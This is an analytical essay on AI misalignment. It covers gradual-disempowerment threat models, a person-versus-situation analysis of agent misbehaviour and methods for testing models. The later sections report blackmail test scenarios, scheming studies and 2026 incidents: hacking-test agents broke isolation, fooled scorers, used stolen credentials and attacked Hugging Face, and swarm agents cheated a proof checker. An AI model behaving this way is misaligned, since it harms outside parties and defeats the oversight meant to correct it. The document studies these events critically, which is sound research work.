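Culture could lose a similar safeguard. Harmful ideas have needed people to spread them, so ideas that destroyed their own communities tended to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea alive because AI passes it on easily. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat displayed in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, though, and people did much of the spreading.

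### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) had already described how such a process might continue regardless of who took part. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times, and the group still gets there.

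In Critch's main story, companies buy software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another in materials, construction, electricity and robotics, until they form a "production web" that can run without outside suppliers. They sell people cheap goods, so courts and regulators find no harm to act on. When people realize that the companies' objectives don't include human survival, society already depends on the web too much to stop it. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

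Critch then varies the details. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business and stricter ones give way. The ending stays the same because competition corrects any departure from faster production. A company that slows down loses business to the others, so if it replaced its AI with a more careful one, another company would lead the web in the same direction. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

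The three versions illustrate this robustness but cannot establish it, because Critch chose how each would end. Replacing every agent at once might also change the ending, as it would with forty hoarders. Critch allows for this, listing both giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction and reducing competitive pressure as useful remedies.

### What an aligned chief executive would do

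The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition can explain why the automated companies in this story produce and invest efficiently, but it does not determine what they do with the proceeds. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could be as automated as any rival and still pay out its profits when the shareholders wanted to buy food. If the shareholders starve while their company prospers, they must have lost control of it. If they lost control because an aligned AI handed the company to a misaligned successor, the failure is an ordinary case of agent-level misalignment.

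An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading. Other companies' AI would give similar warnings, since the outcome would be terrible for their owners too, and could help negotiate a way to avoid it. If water ran short, all of them would work to secure it. Another critic of Critch's post suggested that people could ask their aligned AI to design AI that cooperates better, so aligning each system with its own user might solve much of the wider problem.

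On this view, if the drift continues for years, we should suspect that some of the AI was not well aligned. The argument is powerful because it assumes only that each AI is loyal and competent, not that it cares about humanity at large. Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, and their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with the competition.

### When a warning changes nothing

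Critch replied by imagining a board that regularly meets with its AI chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every company's board would prefer that all companies slowed down, but no board wants its company to be the only one that does.

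In this situation, the board already knows most of what the AI could tell it, but it lacks assurance that its rivals will slow down too. AI could draft an agreement and watch for breaches, but someone would still have to punish a company that broke it. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to produce less can look like a cartel.

The strength of the pressure depends on how much it costs to look after people, which Christiano expects to be very little. Suppose one company grows by 10% a year and another sets aside 1% of its growth for people, so that it grows by 9.9%. After 50 years, the second is still about 96% as large as the first. But if keeping people in charge means waiting for meetings and approvals, and this halves the second company's growth to 5%, it is only a tenth as large as the first after 50 years. Critch thinks that ignoring human values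 gives a company a substantial advantage early on, even if supporting people costs little in the long run. Both could be right if companies can easily afford to support people but consulting them slows a company enough to put it at a serious disadvantage.

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost zero, and very small departures from what the owners want might compound in the same way over many decisions. But that happens only if nobody corrects them. Regular board meetings would be one way to correct them, so the decision to drop the meetings matters more than the size of each error.

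### Whom the AI serves

Christiano's reply works best for shareholders, because the companies' AI answers to them. The clerks who lost their jobs at the wholesaler were never the agent's users. They could have loyal agents of their own, which might find them better jobs or organize a campaign. But an agent can only bargain with what its user has to offer, and if an employer no longer needs clerks, arguing well cannot change that.

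In government, serving an institution can already differ from serving the people it affects. A camera network that does exactly what the police want could be aligned with its operator and still be bad for the people it watches. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six systems, including licence-plate readers and vans with live facial recognition, to identify features that could help a government become authoritarian. It finds that a patchwork of separate systems can contribute to authoritarianism, as a centralized system can, and can escape oversight because no single body controls it. The comparison relies on public information about systems that are often secret, and it identifies risks but does not measure how much freedom people have lost.

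### Seven risks and the evidence for them

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues examine more specific ways AI could weaken institutions. They describe seven and ask how each relates to the alignment of individual models.

| Risk | Some of the evidence they cite | Would better-aligned models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar models narrow public debate | People who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its views | Partly, but current alignment training also narrows what models say |
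| Personal assistants harden users' beliefs | OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 | Yes, if training rewards less flattery |
| Submissions overwhelm public offices | Activists' requests tied up election staff in Maricopa County, Arizona, after the 2020 election | No |
| False or unchecked claims spread faster than corrections | Calls with a fake Joe Biden voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in 2024 | Only against deceptive content |
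| Nobody can audit official decisions | A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer | Partly |
| Governments import a developer's values | Developers write the principles that govern their models | No, because the model is working as its developer intended |
| Citizens lose their leverage | States that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable | No |

The third risk shows most clearly how harmless uses can add up. Suppose a housing agency usually gets about 2,000 comments on a proposed rule and has enough staff to read that many. Then 40,000 people use AI to help them write, and each sends a clear and honest comment. Staff can now read only one in twenty. Nobody gains by holding back, because an unsent comment certainly won't be read. The agency could have AI sort the comments, but any bias in the sorting would determine who gets heard. It could also demand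 longer forms, but these would put off people with little spare time.

Staff might still get a better picture of public opinion by reading a random 2,000 of the 40,000 comments than they used to get from the 2,000 people who had time to write. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly recommend panels of randomly chosen citizens, because mass submissions cannot easily overwhelm them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that all seven risks are already visible to varying degrees. The individual effects are real, but the evidence that AI has caused institutions to stop serving people is much weaker. The activists in Maricopa County did not need advanced AI to overload the office, the fake Biden calls were deliberate misuse, and the evidence about citizens' leverage comes mostly from oil-producing countries. Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, calling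 current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that the way AI is built erodes expertise and isolates people from one another. If they are right, making AI more loyal to its users would not help much.

AI has also helped people act together. When fake advertisements using the faces of public figures spread through social media in Taiwan, the government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms. An AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament passed a law making platforms liable for such advertisements, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the number of these advertisements fell by 94% within a year. This supports Christiano's hope that AI can help people coordinate. But the AI only sped up the discussion, and parliament had to turn the result into an enforceable rule. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation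 at Scale* (2026) likewise concludes that parts of AI-assisted deliberation can work in carefully designed settings, but it does not yet conclude that they work reliably wherever people use them.

### Forecasts of permanent disempowerment

The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear is still a forecast. They quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This estimate is his personal judgment, and nothing observed so far comes close to establishing it.

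Sceptics can question forecasts of gradual disempowerment without assuming that AI will be aligned. According to *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), these forecasts share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. If the disruption also slowed AI development, institutions would have more time to respond. Societies adapted to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that AI may leave only years for changes that used to take decades, and may weaken the institutions that would have to make them.

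For that reason, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that safety reviews ask whether an AI system improves or degrades an institution's ability to notice and correct its errors. This matters for Christiano's argument too, because a warning from an aligned AI helps only people who can still act on it.

### What the two sides mean by aligned

The disagreement depends partly on how strictly "aligned" is defined. If it only means following users' instructions, a society full of aligned AI could still drift as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but if it includes serving everybody's long-term interests, Christiano's claim is true by definition. A fairer test would count an agent as aligned if it warns its user, represents the user faithfully in negotiations and then does as it is told.

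With that standard settled, the two sides would still disagree about whether owners advised by such agents could make agreements that hold, how much speed those owners would lose by keeping people in charge, and what bargaining power people without shares would have. Workers and taxpayers probably have more leverage now than they would after widespread automation. Loyal agents could help them use it to secure a legal right to a share of AI profits while employers and governments still need them. That right would later depend on the courts and police to enforce it, and by then AI might be doing much of their work too.

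## Does misbehaviour come from the model or from its situation?

Christiano's argument depends on AI staying loyal in situations nobody has tested. Claude Opus 4.1 gives us reason to doubt that it will, because it refused the predatory lending request alone but helped with it in a team. An observer could blame either the model or the team. Psychologists argued for more than two decades about whether the person or the situation explains how people behave, and some of what they learned applies to AI agents.

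### How consistent are people?

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that people behave too inconsistently for traits such as friendliness or honesty to predict much. His evidence was that correlations between personality scores and behaviour, or between the same people's behaviour in two situations, seldom exceeded 0.30, or at most 0.40. A correlation is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when one rises in perfect step with the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 leaves 91% unexplained. Psychologists who concluded that circumstances matter more than character became known as situationists.

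Their opponents asked what 0.40 should be compared with. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated the same statistic for famous experiments on the power of situations. People in a hurry were less likely to help a stranger (a correlation of 0.39, ignoring its sign), and people who thought others were present were less likely to help in an emergency (0.38). In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, the correlation between the authority's closeness and obedience was 0.36. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter by Funder, reports that a later review put the typical situational effect at only 0.21. Even 0.40 may be too high for either side. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) warns that effects this large are probably gross overestimates that will rarely hold up in large samples.

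The weak showing of traits therefore never proved that situations were strong. Seymour Epstein made a different point in their defence: a single act is hard to predict, but an average over many acts is much easier, because the ups and downs tend to cancel out. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of r, then averages over two separate sets of k situations have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

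With r = 0.30, averaging over 10 situations raises the correlation to 0.81, and averaging over 25 raises it to 0.91. People's behaviour can therefore vary a lot from day to day and still be consistent when averaged over a season.

A model's score on a safety test is usually an average of this kind. It is more reliable than any single answer, but it hides where the bad answers came from. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare such averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but someone who studied only the averages would understand little about what makes the weather change.

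### If this situation, then that behaviour

Mischel and Shoda looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour changes between situations. They drew on a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours. The observers noted how each child behaved when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then adjusted for how children usually behaved in each situation, which left how each child differed from the others in that situation.

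If those differences were only noise, a child's pattern in one set of observations would not resemble the same child's pattern in another. For verbal aggression, the two patterns correlated at 0.89 for one child and 0.49 for another. The first child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but slightly less so when another child was friendly. Mischel and Shoda chose these two children as illustrations, so the figures are not averages for the camp.

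A disposition can therefore be both stable and conditional. Agent-level misalignment is defined as a disposition to act against a target, so an agent that follows the rules until it sees a colleague break them is misaligned at the agent level, even if it behaves perfectly in every test without a colleague.

### Two ways to misplace the blame

The fundamental attribution error is explaining what someone did by their character and giving too little weight to their circumstances. For example, someone would make this error if they saw forty clinics' agents deplete a wholesaler's stock and called the agents greedy. Situationists thought that people make it constantly. W. W. Norton replies that character has effects large enough for people to notice, so everyday judgments about character are mostly reasonable.

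The reverse error is to blame circumstances for misbehaviour that comes from an agent's disposition. Other buyers faced the same tight market as the hoarding agent without filing their stock under a false product code. Its developers would not explain the false code by saying that the market drove the agent to stockpile.

Both errors come from looking at one agent in one situation. We need to see how other agents behave in that situation to correct the first error, and it also helps to see how the same agent behaves in other situations to correct the second.

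### Testing every model in every environment

A crossed design makes both comparisons at once by running every model in every environment, several times each. The rate of misbehaviour for model i in environment j can then be written as

rate = μ + mᵢ + eⱼ + cᵢⱼ + noise.

Here μ is the overall average, mᵢ is how far model i departs from it across all environments, and eⱼ is how far environment j departs from it across all models. The interaction, cᵢⱼ, is how far model i's behaviour in environment j departs from what those three terms predict, apart from noise. Shen and colleagues' regression was a small version of this, with separate terms for the team, the newer model and their interaction.

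Each combination needs more than one run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses a similar equation for scores that a language model assigns, explains that one run per combination is not enough to separate the interaction from noise. The noise can be large. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, repeating the same scenario produced more variation than changing the scenario did on all nine measures.

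Suppose a company tests two invented models, A and B, alone and in groups, with these rates of misbehaviour:

| | Alone | In a group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| **Model B** | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| **Average** | 2% | 21.5% | 11.75% |

Testing each model on its own would never show the difference, even with a million runs, because both misbehave at the same rate when alone. Fifty runs in groups would probably show it, with about 20 cases of misbehaviour for A and one or two for B.

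Misbehaviour here depends on the combination of model and situation. Models A and B each misbehave in 2% of runs when working alone, but being in a group raises A's rate by 38 percentage points and B's by only 1. Neither the model nor the situation explains this pattern by itself, and adding their average effects doesn't explain it either. Across both situations, A's rate is 9.25 points above the overall average of 11.75%, and B's is 9.25 points below it. Across both models, the rate for working alone is 9.75 points below that average. If these effects simply added together, A alone would misbehave in 11.25% of runs and B alone in −7.25%, which is impossible.

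The share of the variation in misbehaviour due to the model depends on the environments tested as well as on the models, so it cannot be used to divide the blame. In this table, the model accounts for about 32% of the variation between the four rates, the environment for 36% and the interaction for 32%. If the company had used nine solo environments instead of one, with both models at 2% in each, the model's share would have dropped to 5%, even though neither model had changed.

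Replacing A with B in the group reduces misbehaviour from 40% to 3%, and taking A out of the group reduces it to 2%. Either change is enough, so the company can choose the cheaper one.

The table doesn't show which models made up each group. If A's groups consisted of copies of A, A might misbehave in any group, or it might only copy other agents that have already misbehaved. A tester could find out by placing a single A among several Bs. If A still misbehaved 40% of the time, it would be reacting to being in a group at all. If its rate fell to 3%, the misbehaviour would require several As, and limiting each group to one A might be enough.

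### Do models have stable dispositions?

Many tests of models' morals assume that a model has stable values to measure. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) questions this by drawing on the debate about whether people have stable values. Situationists cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, although critics dispute how sound such experiments are.

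*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found that models answered different versions of the same personality question inconsistently, and that small changes in wording had large effects. But a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may have little to do with how it acts. For example, instructing a model to adopt a personality can change its self-description while barely changing its behaviour.

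There is better evidence of stability inside the models. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wrote pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation, such as a conscientious one and a careless one, and looked for internal features that were active for only one of them. One feature was active for 347 of 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of 500 careless ones. After the researchers reworded everything, the figures were 349 and 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words. Turning such features up or down pushed the model's choices in the expected direction in a separate, varied set of situations.

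So at least one model contains something that works like a trait. The model was small, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and larger ones may differ. The experiment also shows only what happens when someone turns the feature up, so it doesn't show that an unaltered model behaves consistently.

### The same four agents in a different order

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, kept the agents the same and changed only the order in which they spoke. They created 5,760 loan applications by combining every value of six attributes, including credit score, income and visa status. Four agents running on the same model assessed each application one after another, in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each agent read what the earlier ones had written, and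 the last one made the decision. There are 24 possible speaking orders.

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Each figure is based on thousands of applications, so random variation should account for only about one percentage point. With the smallest model, approval rates tended to be lower when the risk manager or the regulator spoke first. An applicant's chances could therefore depend on the speaking order, which an engineer might have set without thinking about it.

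Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the structure of the interaction determines safety, and that better-aligned or larger models will not solve the problem. They reject poor alignment as an explanation because the agents were the same in every speaking order. But this can only show that order matters for those agents. Each of them tended to defer to whoever spoke earlier, and a less deferential model's results would probably have varied less with speaking order.

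Their comparison between models is also evidence against the stronger claim. The range was 59 points for the small Llama model and about 22 for the large one. However, larger models did worse on another measure. Their agents agreed with one another in over 99.9% of cases and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, while the small model's agents agreed in about 90% of cases and corrected about a fifth of mistakes.

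The researchers then removed the order by having the four agents judge independently and a fifth combine their opinions. With the small model, the group approved 98% of applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores, which made it useless to a lender. With the large Llama model, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. The same arrangement ruined the small model's judgment but left the large model's mostly intact, so this is an interaction between model and environment, as with A and B. A high approval rate is not in itself a harm. The experiment is strong evidence that order can matter, but the applications were artificial and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how much order matters in a real bank.

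### Do contrived tests reveal dispositions?

Testers usually have to invent the situations they use to study how a model behaves under pressure. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment, where a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the company's account. When models had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals, some from every major provider tested were willing to commit acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. In the best-known scenario, an agent learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed them with it. Anthropic attributed such behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. At the time, a year before agents attacked Hugging Face, the company knew of no such case in real use.

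*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this kind of research with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to talk, but when he reviewed the videos he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that some researchers now prompt models to misbehave in a similar way. According to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, its scenario ruled out other ways for the agent to reach its goal and put the agent under strong pressure.

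They distinguish capability, the ability to do something, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model that blackmails someone in a story written to lead there has shown the capability, but how often it would do so in ordinary work remains unknown. They also suggest using a harmless conflict as a control. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it then learns that another is better. Wavering between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown command could have the same ordinary cause, even though it sounds more sinister.

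Psychologists use the term situational strength for how far a situation leads people to behave the same way, whatever their personalities. A red traffic light stops both bold and cautious drivers, so it reveals little about either. If nearly every model resorts to blackmail in a scenario, we have mostly learned about the scenario. If models behave differently in the same scenario, the difference must come at least partly from the models. Summerfield and colleagues mention a study in which models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so in 8%. Both models faced the same artificial setting, so the setting alone can't explain the gap, although the models may have differed in ability as well as inclination.

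Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone in real life. This is a good objection to claims about a model's real goals, but it is less reassuring about how an agent will behave, because an agent playing a part may be using a real email account. A readiness to play whatever part the situation suggests is also a conditional disposition, and it is dangerous in an agent that reads messages from strangers.

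Rare situations matter too when agents carry out many tasks. Suppose an agent meets a situation like the blackmail scenario once in 100,000 tasks and misbehaves half the time. Over 10 million tasks, it would misbehave about 50 times. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) warns that testers who look only at typical runs will miss the ones that matter most. But the calculation depends on an estimate of how often the situation arises, which a contrived test cannot provide.

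Later experiments have supplied some of the controls the critics wanted. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task it should be able to finish honestly. They could add or remove a threat of replacement, a long-term goal such as self-preservation, or hints about how to pursue that goal. They tested five models for scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five, which looks like an effect of the situation. Hints affected the models differently. Light hints brought models from the Qwen family close to the maximum scheming rate, but OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates.

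These results show which changes make scheming more likely, but not how often it happens in normal use. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models had schemed in it during a trial. Human reviewers also rated a sample of the scenarios only 2.7 out of 4 for solvability, so some agents may have had no honest way to succeed. And, as the critics originally complained, an agent that pursues a goal from its instructions is partly doing as it was told.

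### Where models are unlike people

Testers can restart an agent and put it in the same situation as often as they like, with no memory of earlier runs. The observers at the summer camp could not do this, because a child insulted a second time would remember the first. Repeated runs make it easier to tell whether a model tends to behave a certain way in a particular situation or did so by chance.

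Finding enough different models is harder. Psychologists can compare hundreds of people, but a study of AI agents may include only five models, several of them from the same company. Tens of thousands of runs measure those five precisely without showing how much models vary in general, as the equations in *Ask Which, Not How Good* make clear. Running more copies doesn't help, because a thousand copies of one model are more like one person observed a thousand times than a thousand people.

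The line between model and situation is also less clear because a model's dispositions come from training, which is a situation in its past. People's characters are shaped by their past too, but nobody can rerun a childhood with one change, whereas developers can retrain a model and see what lasts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents to act more safely and then trained them to be more helpful. On a test with 144 tasks, 84% of the gain in safety survived the later training. What we call a disposition can therefore be the lasting effect of an earlier situation.

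Finally, the same company often controls both the model and its situation, so blaming the situation doesn't excuse the company. It may train the model, write the agent's instructions, choose the tools and decide how many copies work together. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* therefore scores the safety of a whole configuration, including the model, prompt, tools and environment, instead of the model alone. But any change to the prompt or tools requires a new score, and nobody can test every combination in advance. Knowing a model's conditional dispositions would help testers choose which combinations to try.

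The choice between the two explanations matters more when different companies control the model and the environment. If a clinic put several copies of model A into one purchasing team and the team misbehaved, A's developer could say it never offered A for use in groups, and the clinic could answer that A passed every test in the developer's documents. Both could be right, and a crossed test before the sale would have shown them the 40%.

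## What do the agent swarms of 2026 show about where misalignment lies?

Two groups of AI agents broke their rules on a large scale in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. In an experiment Google DeepMind published in September, some of the 100 agents cheated at mathematics while others tried to stop them. We could blame the models, the groups or the conditions in which the agents worked. Neither case includes the comparisons that a crossed design would provide, but we can rule out some of the simpler explanations from what the agents did and wrote.

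### From separate tests to a joint attack

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

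*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) bases these figures on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they didn't need to attack anyone to get the flags. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

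### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

There is strong evidence that the individual agents were misaligned. They had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. A few held back. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

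The order of events is also evidence that the agents themselves were misaligned. Many were already looking for ways to cheat when they discovered one another, and that search led them to the message board. The group therefore cannot have created these agents' willingness to cheat, although it may have created their willingness to attack an outside company.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

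| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

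Reasons related to passing the test were much more common than loyalty to other agents. But the two are hard to separate, because information about the scorer would have helped every agent on the board. Wijk and colleagues also say they had no time to check the labels in detail.

### What only the group could do

Some of the agents' projects required more than one agent. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never learn how the scorer handled the answer. With the message board, one agent could volunteer to submit early and arrange for the others to find out what happened next. These experiments often put the volunteer's own task at risk. Some agents looked for others with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

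In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents behaved as a tribe, with shared norms, sacrifices for the group and institutions that outlasted individual members. The agents did develop rules for claiming a job, pausing work and vetoing a plan, but these rules worked unevenly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody answered.

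The sacrifices are better evidence for a group goal, because an agent that cared only about passing its own task would not throw that task away. But many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen a flag they had not earned. One concluded that its own prospects were close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. Another was reluctant to give up its remaining time, but decided that fairness required it to keep its promise.

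That sort of loyalty may come from training. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, a developer could find at least part of the cause in the model.

No single agent seems to have been essential. The best-known coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents had set up a different message board five hours before the main one, so removing the main board's founder would probably have changed little. But we would also expect no single agent to be essential if nearly all of them shared the same bad disposition, like the forty hoarders.

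### Impossible tasks and failed isolation

The test conditions also contributed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets, which they included by mistake, cannot be broken through the specified flaw. The agents that found the message board usually had one of these targets. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to search widely for another way to pass, although these agents could have just failed.

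Isolation had also failed before. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that agents were already using to leave one another messages. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI investigated, fixed the weakness that had given them this access and wiped the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were communicating again by the next day. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

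Better tasks and stronger isolation might therefore have prevented this attack without changing the models, just as a cap on orders can stop a hoarding agent.

### Why the agents that stayed out are not a control group

The share of agents that joined depends on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 that joined were 3.5% of them. They were 58% of the 1,200 that used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

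Many agents may have had no chance to join because they never found the board, so the low figure doesn't show that most were well behaved. Agents that did find it tended to be looking for ways to cheat, so we can't conclude from the high figure that the board made them misbehave. Even the 500 or so that used the board without joining may include many that stopped running before the attack started.

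About 95% of the attacking agents ran on what OpenAI calls a highly-persistent internal model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model. The internal model may have been used for most of them, so these shares do not establish that agents running on it were more likely to attack.

The transcripts weakly suggest that the internal model's agents were more likely to join the attack than Sol's. A search for agents that had used the main board found 1,074 running on the internal model and 122 on Sol. If about 35 of the 700 attackers (5%) ran on Sol, then about 29% of Sol's agents on the board joined, compared with about 62% of the internal model's. But the 5% is approximate, and the two models' agents may have run at different times or for different lengths of time. In any case, some of Sol's agents took part, so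 the behaviour was not confined to one experimental model.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the internal model's persistence came from its training, because OpenAI removed some details of that training from the published account. The model's name could be read to mean that OpenAI had trained it to keep going at any cost. OpenAI says it was a research model not intended for release. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, its developers had neither left out safety training nor built it to display dangerous behaviour.

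### An investigation done largely by AI

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They could not read them all, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. These analysis agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The researchers saw no case of an analysis agent lying to them, but they cannot rule it out.

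The basic counts are more reliable than the findings about motives, which nobody can check as directly. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board, traced 93 to the exact actions that had sent them, and linked another six to an agent in their set.

The investigators couldn't compare how the internal model behaves alone with how it behaves among other agents, because they had no transcripts of agents that never used the board and couldn't run the model themselves. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, which we would most need to answer before blaming the model.

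### Cheats and whistleblowers at DeepMind

Google DeepMind openly gave its agents the means of communication that OpenAI's agents had improvised. The Indian Express gives the paper's title as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* and describes the channels as a message board, private messages and a shared library. According to *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), all 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and worked on 71 mathematical problems. Their instructions required genuine proofs, but the automatic checker did not fully test whether a proof established the intended statement. Agents could report bugs and concerns through a separate feedback system.

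Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reports that the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a way to get worthless proofs past the checker. The system automatically added accepted proofs to the shared library, where other agents could learn the trick. Over the next 27 minutes, agents began to "solve" the remaining problems.

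Infobae gives this breakdown of the agents' behaviour:

| Behaviour | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Chose to use the trick | 9 |
| Resisted at first, then used it | 5 |
| Refused to use it, and in some cases reported others | 24 |
| Never noticed it | 62 |

Only 14% of the agents cheated, but among the 38 that noticed the trick, 37% did. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, writes that a quarter of the swarm blew the whistle. According to Infobae, that quarter includes agents that refused to cheat but did not report others.

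The Indian Express reports that some of the agents that objected went beyond refusing and audited false proofs, warned their peers, organized boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checker.

All the agents ran on the same model, so differences between models cannot explain why some cheated and others objected. The agents may have seen different messages, come across the trick at different times, or differed by chance. The clearest sign of group influence is that five agents changed their minds after seeing others get ahead. But that is only five agents, and unsolved problems were also running out, which may have contributed to the change.

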